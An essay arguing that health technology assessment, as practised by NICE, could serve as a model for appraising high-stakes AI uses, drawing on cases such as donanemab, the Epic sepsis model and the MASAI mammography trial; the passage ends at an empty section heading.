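# Health technology assessment as a model for governing high-stakes uses of AI

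## What health technology assessment is, and what it would mean to apply it to AI

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured evaluation of whether a health technology is worth using for a stated purpose, compared with current practice. Health technologies include medicines, medical devices, diagnostic tests, surgical procedures and ways of organising care. Researchers in the United States and Europe developed the field in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Health Technology Assessment in Osteoporosis*, and many governments have since set up HTA agencies, partly to contain the cost of health care. The leading associations in the field released a common definition in 2020. Under that definition, as reported in *Connecting minds and catalyzing collaboration*, HTA uses explicit methods to work out the value of a technology at different points in its life, so as to inform decisions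 about a fair and efficient health system. *Patients and public are important stakeholders in health technology assessment* lists the questions an HTA agency asks, which are whether the technology works, for whom, how well, at what cost, and how it compares with what is already in use.

England's agency, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), issues guidance to the National Health Service (NHS), and its work already covers AI tools for health care. There is generally no comparable body for other high-stakes uses of AI, meaning those in decisions that can seriously affect a person's health, livelihood or liberty. An employer can buy a system that ranks job applicants, or a police force can buy one that matches faces, without any outside body first judging whether it does better than the practice it replaces.

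### Permission to sell and a reason to buy

Licensing, which gives permission to sell a product, is separate from HTA. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines on evidence of safety, quality and efficacy, and NICE then considers whether the NHS should pay for them. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulation could learn from other sectors, point out that NICE can still reject a safe and effective medicine, for example because an existing one works as well for less money.

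The Alzheimer's drug donanemab shows how much the two answers can differ. It clears the protein beta-amyloid from the brain. In the main trial, 860 patients received the drug and 876 received a placebo infusion. The MHRA's *Donanemab licensed for early stages of Alzheimer's disease in adult patients* (2024) reports that at 76 weeks the disease had progressed 22% more slowly in the treated group, a delay of 1.4 months. In patients with low to medium levels of a second protein, tau, the delay was 4.4 months. Some patients suffered swelling or small bleeds in the brain, and the risk was highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene. The licence the MHRA granted on 23 October 2024 excluded those people.

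In June 2025 NICE rejected the same drug, donanemab, for NHS use. Its committee did not dispute that the drug slows the disease, or that a slower decline would matter to patients and their carers. NICE's *Final draft guidance finds benefits of 2 Alzheimer's treatments remain too small* puts the delay in moving from mild to moderate disease at four to six months. The committee objected that this benefit was small for the price of the drug and its infusions, that long-term evidence was missing, and that paying for the drug could displace other treatments that do patients more good, a loss economists call the opportunity cost.

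Licensing and HTA differ in what they weigh a drug against. For donanemab, the MHRA weighed the drug's benefits against its risks, while NICE weighed it against the care that patients get now and whatever else the NHS could do with the money. A licence, like an HTA decision, can also be limited to particular uses, and donanemab's covers only some patients at one stage of one disease.

A more recent case is largely about price. In December 2025 the MHRA approved lenacapavir, an injection given every six months that prevents HIV infection with close to 100% efficacy, and in September 2026 NICE turned it down. Collins (2026), in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, regards the science as settled and blames the manufacturer's price for the decision. NICE's document also raised gaps in the evidence, which he considers tangential. He writes as an advocate for access to the drug, but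 even on his account NICE was answering a question about price that the licence had left open.

### One appraisal, step by step

Donanemab also illustrates NICE's procedure well, because it has gone through nearly every step, some of them more than once.

- **Topic selection.** NICE took the drug on because it expected guidance to help the NHS realise the clinical benefit, address inequalities in use and make the best use of its resources.
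- **Scope.** NICE fixed the question: the clinical and cost effectiveness of donanemab, within its licence, for mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia caused by Alzheimer's disease.
- **Outside assessment.** The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, submitted its evidence, and an academic group, the Southampton Health Technology Assessments Centre, reviewed it.
- **Committee.** An independent committee considered the submission, the outside review and the responses of stakeholders, as NICE's *Donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025) records.
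- **Consultation.** NICE put out negative draft recommendations for comment, and then NICE agreed with the company to hold a second consultation and a third committee discussion so that the committee could consider additional data.
- **Final draft and appeal.** NICE issued its final draft guidance in June 2025, and stakeholders had until 3 July to appeal.

Lilly did appeal, and so did Eisai, the maker of a similar drug, lecanemab, that NICE had rejected at the same time. Panels heard the two cases in January 2026 and upheld several grounds in each, according to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026). One ground was that Eisai had had too little time to respond to an NHS England document on the cost of infusions. The committee met again on 8 July 2026, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE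 about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026) reported at the end of that month that both companies were still in discussions. NICE normally publishes its guidance next, then monitors it and can update it. In this case, 21 months had passed since the licence without a settled answer, which is a long time for a drug. A version of an AI system may well be obsolete after that long.

AI tools usually take a different and often shorter route. NICE's HealthTech programme covers devices, diagnostics and digital technologies, including AI. Its manual gives typical timings of about 10 weeks for scoping and 12 to 30 weeks for assessment (NICE, 2025). Companies answer NICE's requests for evidence instead of making a formal submission, and NICE expects most of these evaluations to cover several competing products together. Recommendations apply only to the uses named in the scope, so if a committee recommended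 a tool for flagging suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays, a hospital could not cite that guidance to support using it to rule out pneumonia.

HTA includes both assessment in the narrow sense and appraisal, and the distinction matters a good deal for AI. Assessment is the technical review of evidence and cost, while appraisal is the committee's judgement on what to recommend. In an older NICE methods guide, assessment consists of a systematic review of the evidence and an economic evaluation, which an independent academic group carries out or checks. The committee then hears from clinicians, patients and health service managers, and applies its judgement to a range of factors.

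Estimating how many months donanemab gains for patients is assessment, and deciding whether those months justify the care that others would lose is appraisal. The two sometimes overlap. After the appeals, the committee had to reconsider, among other points, how it had valued the effect on carers' quality of life, which is partly a question of measurement and partly a question of whose life should count.

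The separation is between the people who decide and the people who did the calculations, and the seller can still contribute to the calculations. In an appraisal like donanemab's, the manufacturer submits the evidence. The academic group criticises that submission before it reaches an independent committee, and can recommend that NICE ask for more analysis. Drawing on medicines and finance, Smakman and Davies similarly argue that regulated AI companies may contribute to the standards but should not "mark their own homework". The developer or deployer who writes an impact assessment, which describes a system's likely effects, is often the party that wants to go ahead with the system.

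### Agencies that advise and agencies that bind

NICE, founded in 1999, is one of a varied group of health technology assessment bodies, and some of its guidance is more binding than the rest. Donanemab went through a technology appraisal. Under regulations made in 2013, NHS bodies must fund treatments that NICE recommends in these appraisals, normally within three months (NICE, 2022). HealthTech guidance carries no such duty, so a hospital can decide not to buy an AI tool that NICE recommends.

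Germany divides the work between two bodies. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), founded in 2004, assesses the evidence and advises. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), on which doctors, hospitals and health insurers have seats, makes the decisions, which bind the statutory insurers. For a new medicine, the practical issue is usually price. The G-BA determines how much benefit the drug adds to existing treatment, and the insurers' association and the manufacturer negotiate the price on that basis.

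France and Canada have advisory systems. In France, a committee of the Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS) rates a medicine's benefit and its improvement on existing treatments. Ministers then decide whether public insurance will cover it, and a separate committee negotiates the price. Canada's Drug Agency, known until 2024 as the Canadian Agency for Drugs and Technologies in Health, sends recommendations to the federal, provincial and territorial drug plans, and each plan makes its own decision. Quebec has its own institute.

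European agencies have cooperated on HTA for two decades. *The development of HTA collaboration in Europe* (2022) dates their network, EUnetHTA, to 2006 and describes how a 2011 directive on cross-border care led to a voluntary network of member states. *European Collaboration in Health Technology Assessment (HTA)* (Erdös, Ettinger and colleagues, 2019) recounts how more than 70 agencies came to work together through EUnetHTA. The EU's HTA Regulation, adopted in 2021, made part of this cooperation mandatory. Since January 2025, member states have jointly assessed the clinical evidence on new cancer medicines and on advanced therapies such as gene therapies. By 2030 this requirement will extend to all new medicines that go through the EU's central licensing procedure. The joint report describes how a medicine's effects compare with those of the alternatives and how certain the comparison is,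 but it must not include a judgement on whether the added benefit is worth having. Each state must give the report due consideration, then makes that judgement itself and decides on price and payment.

This division is appealing for AI because several countries could share one technical assessment of a system that screens job applications, and each could then decide how to weigh faster recruitment against the risk of unfair rejections. However, countries may be able to share less of the assessment for AI than for medicines. A drug is chemically the same in every country, whereas an AI system depends on local data, staff and working habits, and Smakman and Davies note that the same system can perform very differently in another setting. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports a wider gap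 between test conditions and real use for AI than for drugs and devices. A shared assessment might therefore establish what a system can do under stated conditions, and leave each buyer to show that its own conditions are similar.

### The proposal

The proposal can be stated as a testable claim that, for each high-stakes use of an AI system, an independent public body could compare that use with current practice and reach a decision it can defend in public. The body could recommend the use, allow it conditionally while evidence is collected, confine it to research, or reject it. These options correspond to the four types of recommendation in NICE's HealthTech manual, so the open question is whether they still make sense for AI used in decisions about jobs or arrests.

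The claim could fail in several places. A comparison needs a known starting point, and many employers have little idea how well their interviews pick out good staff. It also needs a way to add up unlike effects. NICE has a common unit of health, but neither hiring nor policing has an accepted equivalent. NICE's case against donanemab also rested on a fixed budget, in which money for one group of patients comes out of the care of another. By contrast, when a company buys screening software, much of the potential loss falls on applicants, who have no part in the purchase and may never learn that the software rejected them. A refusal by NICE also matters because the NHS is by far the largest buyer of health care in England, whereas thousands of separate employers would have no such reason to follow a similar body's advice.

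No scheme of this kind appears to exist outside health care, and detailed proposals for one are hard to find, though parts of the idea may exist under other names, such as audit or procurement policy. Smakman and Davies come fairly close to proposing one. They want independent bodies to lead the development of metrics for AI, and regulators to look at efficacy as well as safety. They observed in 2024 that the new AI laws in the EU and some US states did not adequately require anyone to assess whether systems work. But they base their model mainly on the licensing of medicines. They value NICE as a check on the MHRA, but do not suggest a counterpart to NICE that would compare each use of AI with current practice.

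Within health care, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues ask more directly whether authorisation should apply to an AI product as a whole or to more specific uses, closer to the people affected. They reviewed literature from 2016 to 2020 and found 28 articles on what sets AI apart from other health technologies. The difficulties they report include that AI tools can reach clinics within months of their development, before the evidence that HTA normally expects is available, and that a significant number never go through HTA, particularly in the United States. Much of this literature consists of arguments about what might go wrong, so it is better evidence of scholars' concerns than of how often AI tools perform worse than expected in practice. It also predates today's general-purpose models. The same model can now summarise a patient's notes and rank job applicants, which strengthens the case for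 appraising each use but also makes the number of possible appraisals much larger.

The claim can be tested in three fields. Health care is the most favourable, because NICE has already appraised AI tools there and has a payer to advise. In hiring, software that screens and ranks applicants is mostly bought privately, and the people it affects most are not its customers. In policing, a false facial recognition match can contribute to the arrest of an innocent person, and some people would say that no gain in efficiency can make up for that.

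## Defining what is being appraised

Every NICE appraisal starts from a scope, a written definition of the question that sets out the people affected, the technology as staff would use it, the comparator and the outcomes that count. In its HealthTech manual, NICE wants the population defined as precisely as possible, including any groups for whom the technology may work less well. The comparator is what would happen without the technology. This is usually established NHS practice, which may mean doing nothing, but it can also be an option recommended in existing guidance from NICE or another body. The scope can also specify who operates the technology, in what setting and at what test threshold, along with any new equipment or staffing it needs. The outcomes should be those that matter to the decision, even if nobody has measured them yet. This makes it harder for a company to narrow the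 question to fit the studies it already has.

A recommendation applies only within its scope because the evidence and costs behind it relate to one comparison. Suppose an AI tool scores breast-screening scans for signs of cancer. A hospital might use it to pick out scans for another look after human readers have cleared them, or to rule women out, so that nobody reads the lowest-scoring scans. Every part of the scope differs between these two uses, even though the software is the same.

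| | Flagging scans for a second look | Ruling women out |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Women whose scans human readers have cleared | All women who attend screening |
| Intervention | The tool, plus a reader who re-examines flagged scans | The tool alone for low scores, human readers for the rest |
| Comparator | No further check | Two human readers for every scan |
| Main outcomes | Extra cancers found, needless recalls, added reading time | Cancers missed, reading time saved |

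Suppose 10,000 women attend, 80 of them have cancer, and the tool gives 8 of those 80 a low score. If the hospital uses the tool for second looks, the eight women are no worse off than they are now, since two people have already read their scans. If the hospital uses it to rule women out, nobody looks at those eight scans, and the harm depends on how many of the eight cancers human readers would have caught. The tool detects 90% of cancers in both cases, but that figure alone does not show whether either use is a good idea. NICE also will not issue HealthTech guidance on a use that a product's regulatory approval does not cover, so a manufacturer with approval only for second looks would have to go back to the regulator before NICE could issue guidance on ruling women out.

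### A product that keeps changing

A scope of this kind assumes that the technology stays the same. That holds for donanemab, which will be the same antibody in ten years, but an AI service may be different next month because its supplier can replace the underlying model, rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions that steer it), change the data it draws on or adjust its safety filters. The hospital can change the service's settings too.

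NICE commissioned a review of the problem from its Decision Support Unit, based at the University of Sheffield. In *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*, Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) drew on 37 documents and made 12 non-binding recommendations. They found that work on governance and methods had progressed further than research on outcomes, so there is little data on how often the difficulties they describe arise.

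The brief for the NICE Decision Support Unit's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)* equates frontier AI with highly capable general-purpose models. In the review, Hill and colleagues instead define a technology as frontier AI if its effects on care, costs and risk depend on how people configure, integrate and govern it, and if it can change in ways that matter after deployment. They do not use size or novelty as criteria. A locally installed tool that gives a yes or no answer on a suspected collapsed lung, with infrequent and controlled updates, would not usually qualify. This definition is more useful for HTA than one based on capability because it sorts products by how hard they are to appraise. But it may be difficult to tell in advance whether a product qualifies, and they accept that NICE might need evidence about updates and monitoring before it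 can decide.

Their main example is an AI "copilot" inside an electronic patient record, like the tools the American company Epic Systems has built into its records software. A copilot can draft notes, summarise a patient's history and prepare follow-up actions. One hospital might use it to draft notes that a clinician must edit and sign. In another, the same product might fill in fields of the record by itself and trigger further steps unless someone overrides it. A clinician in the first hospital has a chance to catch a mistake before it enters the record, but a clinician in the second may not.

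Hill and colleagues call this intervention instability. It leads to evidence decay, in which even a good study becomes less relevant as the system in use diverges from the one researchers tested. Evidence on drugs also ages, because new treatments arrive and the mix of patients changes, but the drug itself stays the same. With AI, both the technology and its surroundings can change, sometimes without a new version number. A supplier that updates a cloud service every month may make a series of small changes that each seem low-risk but together alter the tool's accuracy or how much clinicians rely on it.

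Fixed review dates are a weak safeguard against this. NICE often used to promise in its technology appraisals that it would review them after a set period, but according to the report, NICE rarely did. This was partly because new evidence was often expected from registries that nobody analysed consistently, so NICE could not tell whether a review was worthwhile until someone had done much of the work of reviewing.

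### Tying guidance to a version

The report mainly proposes that NICE tie each recommendation to a stated version, configuration and scope of use. The company would supply a structured specification covering the core model, the software that coordinates it, the sources it retrieves information from, the prompt templates and the safety filters. The specification would also cover who the users are, where they check or override the system, how it connects to other software, and which tasks fall outside the recommendation. A hospital that later switched on a function not included in the specification could no longer rely on the guidance.

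NICE could not repeat an appraisal after every update, so it would specify in advance what triggers a review. Suggested triggers include a new intended use or patient group, a different role in the care pathway, greater autonomy, major new links to other software and changes to safety measures. Events during use, such as a safety concern or worse results in one group of patients, would also count. For example, a triage tool might flag high-risk patients for a clinician to check. If a service later let the tool prioritise appointments automatically, or skip the clinician's check for low-risk cases, that would trigger a review even if the tool's name and model had stayed the same.

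It is hard to decide how large a change should trigger a review. A strict threshold gives suppliers a reason to make changes quietly, while a loose one lets changes that affect a tool's value go unreviewed. Someone also has to report the change, and a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has altered the settings. Hill and colleagues therefore want contracts to specify who monitors changes and who requests a review. NICE already expects companies to report significant changes that affect evidence collection during conditional use.

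Companies would also submit a change plan setting out which updates they expect, how they will test them and when they will notify NICE. NICE would use the plan to decide what should prompt a review, but would not approve the plan itself.

Another recommendation is to treat the human and the AI together as the intervention. If a company claims that its copilot saves time, the relevant figure is the time saved minus the time a clinician spends checking the draft. NICE would look at training, how the system conveys uncertainty and how staff override it, because a tool that is accurate in testing can still do harm if staff trust it too readily.

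The report ranks its recommendations by how easily NICE could adopt them.

| Feasibility | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| High, near term | Justify the comparator at scoping; reflect costs and uncertainty over the product's life; appraise the human and the AI together; disclose the evaluated use and its limits |
| Moderate, with some development | Tie guidance to version, configuration and scope, with review triggers; analyse whether evidence transfers to the NHS and plan UK data collection; use conditional recommendations; add a frontier AI checklist |
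| Lower, longer term | Require a structured system specification; require change plans; account for the work and cost of procurement, security and upkeep; build NICE's capacity to assess frontier AI |

The report rates tying guidance to a configuration as moderately feasible, but NICE can hardly do this without the structured specification, which the report puts in the hardest group. The four easiest measures would mostly improve an appraisal at the time the committee makes it, while those that would show whether it still holds a year later would take longer to introduce. In its delivery plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE promises work on how to evaluate "dynamic AI products" and on which AI technologies it will assess, but does not commit to any of the 12 recommendations.

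### What a change control plan can cover

Device regulators have their own partial solution, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) describe it as a manufacturer's plan that specifies certain modifications to a device, the methods for making and controlling them, and an assessment of their impact. The current US guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains.

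A plan suits maintenance that the manufacturer can foresee. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, on lessons from a scheme that tests how regulation works for AI devices, gives the example of correcting a model whose performance has degraded. The manufacturer needs sound methods for comparing performance before and after the change, and the device must stay within its intended use. For the breast-screening tool, a plan could allow retraining when accuracy slips, but it could not change the tool's use from second looks to ruling women out.

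In Britain, the National Commission, an independent group that the MHRA set up in 2025 to advise on new rules, published its recommendations in September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the Commission's finding that the current framework does not easily allow the regular updating that AI models need. The Commission wants the MHRA to provide a way to authorise changes in advance. At their March meeting, commissioners had asked whether one plan for such changes could cover a whole category of technology or only a specific product, which would matter a good deal for general-purpose models.

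A PCCP would help an HTA body but would not replace its review triggers. The regulator checks that an updated device is still safe and performs as it should, but a device can meet that standard and still become worse value. For example, an update to the screening tool might find a few more cancers but send many more healthy women for biopsies. That update could meet every criterion in the plan and still worsen the balance of benefit, harm and cost on which the committee based its recommendation. The manufacturer's plan may also not cover changes that a hospital makes to its own prompts or working practices.

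Some AI tools fall outside device regulation. HTN reports that, under MHRA guidance, some products intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Recruitment and police software has no device regulator to approve a plan for changes either, so an appraisal body in those fields would have to run its own change control system.

### When the user builds the product

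All of this assumes that a company has a product to submit. But an employer can write a page of instructions for a general-purpose model and use it to rank job applicants the same afternoon. A police force that uses a model to summarise incident reports can add a sentence telling it to rate the urgency of each one. Nobody sold either of them a tool for that purpose, so it is unclear who should answer an appraiser's questions. Hill and colleagues consider a similar case, in which one organisation supplies a system, a third party hosts it and NHS providers configure it. Their proposals concern health care, though, and most of them assume there is a manufacturer.

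The model's developer would make a poor sponsor for such an appraisal. It knows how it trained and tested the model, but not who is applying for the job or what the recruiter does with the ranking, and it cannot compare the result with the employer's existing practice. The employer or police force is the better sponsor because it chose the use and can describe what it did before. But it cannot inspect the model's internals or control every update, so the developer would need to commit to disclosing versions and giving notice of changes.

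The product would be the whole arrangement: a named model version, its instructions, the data it receives, any cut-off score and the person who acts on the output. A recruiter who interviews only the ten top-ranked applicants is using a different product from one who reads every application before consulting the ranking.

This answer soon becomes expensive, since each employer's page of instructions could count as a separate product to appraise. NICE can define an intervention as a class of technologies that share features or functions, such as laboratory tests for a particular genetic marker. An appraisal body could similarly define a class of ranking systems by the data they may use, the task and the human check, and leave each employer to show that its system belongs to the class. The comparison with laboratory tests is limited, because two models given the same instructions may rank the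 same people differently. Employers would probably have to run their systems on a common set of applications as well as describe them.

The comparator may also be hard to define. According to the report, some clinicians already use general-purpose AI without their employer's approval, and some recruiters may well do the same. NICE usually leaves the technology under appraisal out of the comparator, even if some people already use it. For hiring, that could mean comparing the new system with an entirely human process that parts of the organisation have already abandoned.

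A general assistant on every police officer's computer is even harder to define because it has no particular use to put in a scope. An appraisal body could reasonably refuse to appraise the assistant as a whole and consider only named tasks. It could also require restrictions that stop officers from using the assistant for anything else. Hill and colleagues suggest similar measures, including constrained workflows and limits on what a system can do.

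### How far existing practice helps

HTA has long dealt with technologies that vary from place to place. The results of an operation depend partly on the surgeon, and a screening programme depends on the clinics that run it. NICE's separate guidance on interventional procedures, including surgery, makes recommendations about the procedure even when it involves a particular device. Hill and colleagues also regard many of the difficulties with frontier AI as familiar, such as poorly described usual care or evidence from specialist centres that may not apply elsewhere. NICE can respond by recommending a tool only for hospitals with the necessary record systems, oversight and trained staff.

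This is a good reply to the objection that AI performs differently at different sites. It should also work for recruitment software that many employers buy in much the same form. It is less convincing on change over time. A surgeon knows when she has adopted a new technique, but a hospital or employer may never learn that its supplier has altered a model. The report treats these frequent and often hard-to-see changes as the main thing that sets frontier AI apart.

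Surgery is also a narrow precedent. NICE judges procedures on efficacy and safety, whereas its HealthTech guidance also covers cost effectiveness. The precedent shows that a committee can define a variable practice well enough to judge its efficacy and safety, but leaves open whether anyone can reliably estimate its cost effectiveness.

An employer or police force that configures its own model could still make appraisal possible by fixing the model version and instructions, logging every change, and accepting that a recommendation lapses if it departs from that version or those instructions. It would then have to forgo newer models, which developers now release every few months, or return for review when it wanted one. Without some such commitment, an appraisal body would have no fixed system to compare with current practice.

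## Judging whether the system improves outcomes

Once the scope defines a system and its comparator, assessors look for evidence of how the two differ. They start with a systematic review, a search for every relevant study under rules set in advance, so that nobody can pick only the favourable results. NICE considers all types of evidence on HealthTech products, including unpublished data and studies from abroad. Its assessors judge the quality of studies using a checklist for each study design and flag any outcome in the scope for which they found no suitable data.

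Assessors usually give the most weight to randomised trials. When people are assigned at random to the new technology or to current practice, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody measured. In an observational study, clinicians or patients make that choice. If a hospital first tries a tool on its best-staffed wards, patients there may do better whether or not the tool helps. Researchers can adjust for differences they recorded, such as age, but not for those they missed. Observational studies can follow more people for longer in ordinary conditions, though, and may pick up rare harms that a trial would miss.

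Many studies measure a surrogate, an outcome that stands in for the one that matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial of AI support in colonoscopy with 685 patients. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI support, up from 40.4% without it. Most of the gain was in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure cancers or deaths. A committee would need other evidence that removing small adenomas prevents cancer before it could count the increase in detection as a health benefit.

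Often no trial compares two rival products directly, so assessors compare them indirectly, through a comparator that separate trials share. Suppose tool A finds 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 women than human readers do in one trial, and tool B finds 1.0 more in another. The estimated difference between the tools is 0.5 per 1,000, but it carries the uncertainty of both trials. If each result has a standard error of 0.4, the difference has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, so A may well be no better than B. The calculation assumes that the women and the human readers were similar in the two trials.

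Assessors must also judge whether a study's results apply to local practice, since accuracy can vary with the setting, the equipment and the skill of the staff. With AI, they must check whether the study tested the current version. NICE may consider studies of an earlier version, but assessors should comment on how appropriate that is.

### More evidence for riskier uses

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last updated in 2022, sets out what evidence NHS buyers should expect for a digital product. They do not have to use it. NICE sorts products into three tiers by their intended purpose:

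- **Tier A** products save money or staff time, like software that manages non-clinical staffing.
- **Tier B** products help people to communicate about their health, keep a health diary or find general advice.
- **Tier C** products inform or drive clinical decisions, diagnose a condition or treat it.

NICE wants evidence of a successful UK pilot and an agreed plan for measuring use and performance over time in every tier. Only tier C products also need evidence of effectiveness. A product that treats a condition needs at least one high-quality study comparing it with current NHS care, preferably a randomised trial. A company may submit accuracy studies for a diagnostic product, but NICE warns that accuracy alone does not demonstrate clinical utility, so the company may have to link its results to other studies of what happens to patients after diagnosis. NICE tolerates less uncertainty when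 a late or wrong diagnosis could lead to death or lasting disability.

Sorting products by purpose would work well enough outside medicine. Software that schedules job interviews resembles a tier A product, while software that decides who gets an interview belongs with tier C. However, NICE accepts concordance studies, which show that a diagnostic product agrees with current practice. These would transfer badly to hiring, because agreement with recruiters would show only that the software reproduces their choices, including any prejudice in them.

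### From prediction to benefit

A prediction cannot help anyone until somebody acts on it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about systems used in courts, hospitals and schools, where telling a decision-maker that a risk is 80% does not in itself change the outcome. For a system to do any good, its prediction must be accurate and must change someone's decision, that decision must lead to a different action, and the action must improve the outcome.

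An accurate model can still fail if it predicts the wrong thing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used health care costs as a proxy for need, and by that measure it looked equally reliable for Black and white patients. But Black patients had lower costs at the same level of need because they faced barriers to care. When researchers measured need more directly, they found large racial disparities.

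An accurate model may also leave decisions unchanged. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial that gave some doctors access to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Those doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without access scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Today's models are much stronger, but the trial shows that people can have accurate advice and hardly benefit from it. They can also trust advice too much. In another trial, wrong suggestions misled doctors who had received AI training.

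Even a good decision needs staff, beds or money to carry it out. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because the same limited staff had to respond to more patients.

Finally, the action itself may not work. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout found little or no effect on students' success, whereas a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. One difficulty is that most models rank people by risk, and the people at highest risk are not always the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose extra nursing would cut an older patient's risk of deterioration from 60% to 58% and a younger patient's from 30% to 15%. A hospital that prioritised by risk would send the nurse to the older patient,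 although the younger one would benefit far more. There may be good moral reasons to help the worst-off first, but Raji and colleagues want organisations to make that choice openly rather than by default when they adopt a risk score.

They also want evaluators to measure a tool's effect on decisions separately from the effect of those decisions on outcomes. If staff ignore the tool's warnings, better training or a clearer display might help. If staff act on the warnings and patients do no better, the hospital needs a better treatment. Comparing only final outcomes with and without the tool cannot show which of these problems the hospital has.

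### The Epic sepsis model

The medical records company Epic supplied hospitals with a model that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported AUROC was over 0.80. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in 2021 on 38,455 hospitalisations. Its AUROC was only 0.63, as *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports. It missed 67% of sepsis cases, yet generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, or about 6,900.

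Some invented figures illustrate how little patients might benefit. Of every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would flag 33. If staff had already recognised the illness in 15 of them, the alerts would identify 18 more. If staff acted on half of those alerts, nine patients would get earlier treatment, and if that saved one in ten of them, the model would save about one life. Staff would also have to deal with false alarms, which could make them slower to respond to real ones. Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but not its effect on patients, so their study does not show that the model harmed anyone.

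Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023, so the 2021 figures no longer fairly describe the product, and a buyer would need an outside test of the revised version. Other sepsis tools have better evidence. Liu and colleagues report that one tool increased treatment, and researchers have shown that a system of this kind can work at a second location. Deaths fell after a hospital introduced another tool, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in care as the cause.

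Refitting a model to local data can sometimes correct weak results in a new hospital. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC fell to 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. After they refitted it, the AUROC rose to 0.75.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested much more of the chain. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

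The AI system, Transpara version 1.7, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The trial therefore tested the software together with a rule for using it, much as the scope of a health technology assessment would define the intervention.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This rate is still a surrogate for deaths, but a better one than the number of cancers found, because a tool could raise that number by finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

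| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading met the non-inferiority criterion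 because the interval's upper limit, 1.18, is below 1.20.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. The reduction may be real, but the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1, so it could also be due to chance. The trial is much stronger evidence that one radiologist can safely read most scans with AI than that AI prevents interval cancers.

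It also leaves open how much the extra detection helps women. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within the two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may spare women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused trouble, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real benefit, but some overdiagnosed cancers could look the same. Higher sensitivity doesn't establish the benefit either, because sensitivity counts every cancer found as a success, even if it was overdiagnosed. As Sánchez points out, none of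 the three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

An English committee would also ask whether MASAI's results apply to England and to newer versions of the software. Sweden invites women for screening every 18 months to two years, while England does so every three years, which gives missed cancers longer to appear. The software also changed in the almost five years between the first women joining MASAI and the publication of its main result in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. This is encouraging evidence about accuracy, although it does not show how radiologists would work with the new scores.

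### When people adapt to the tool

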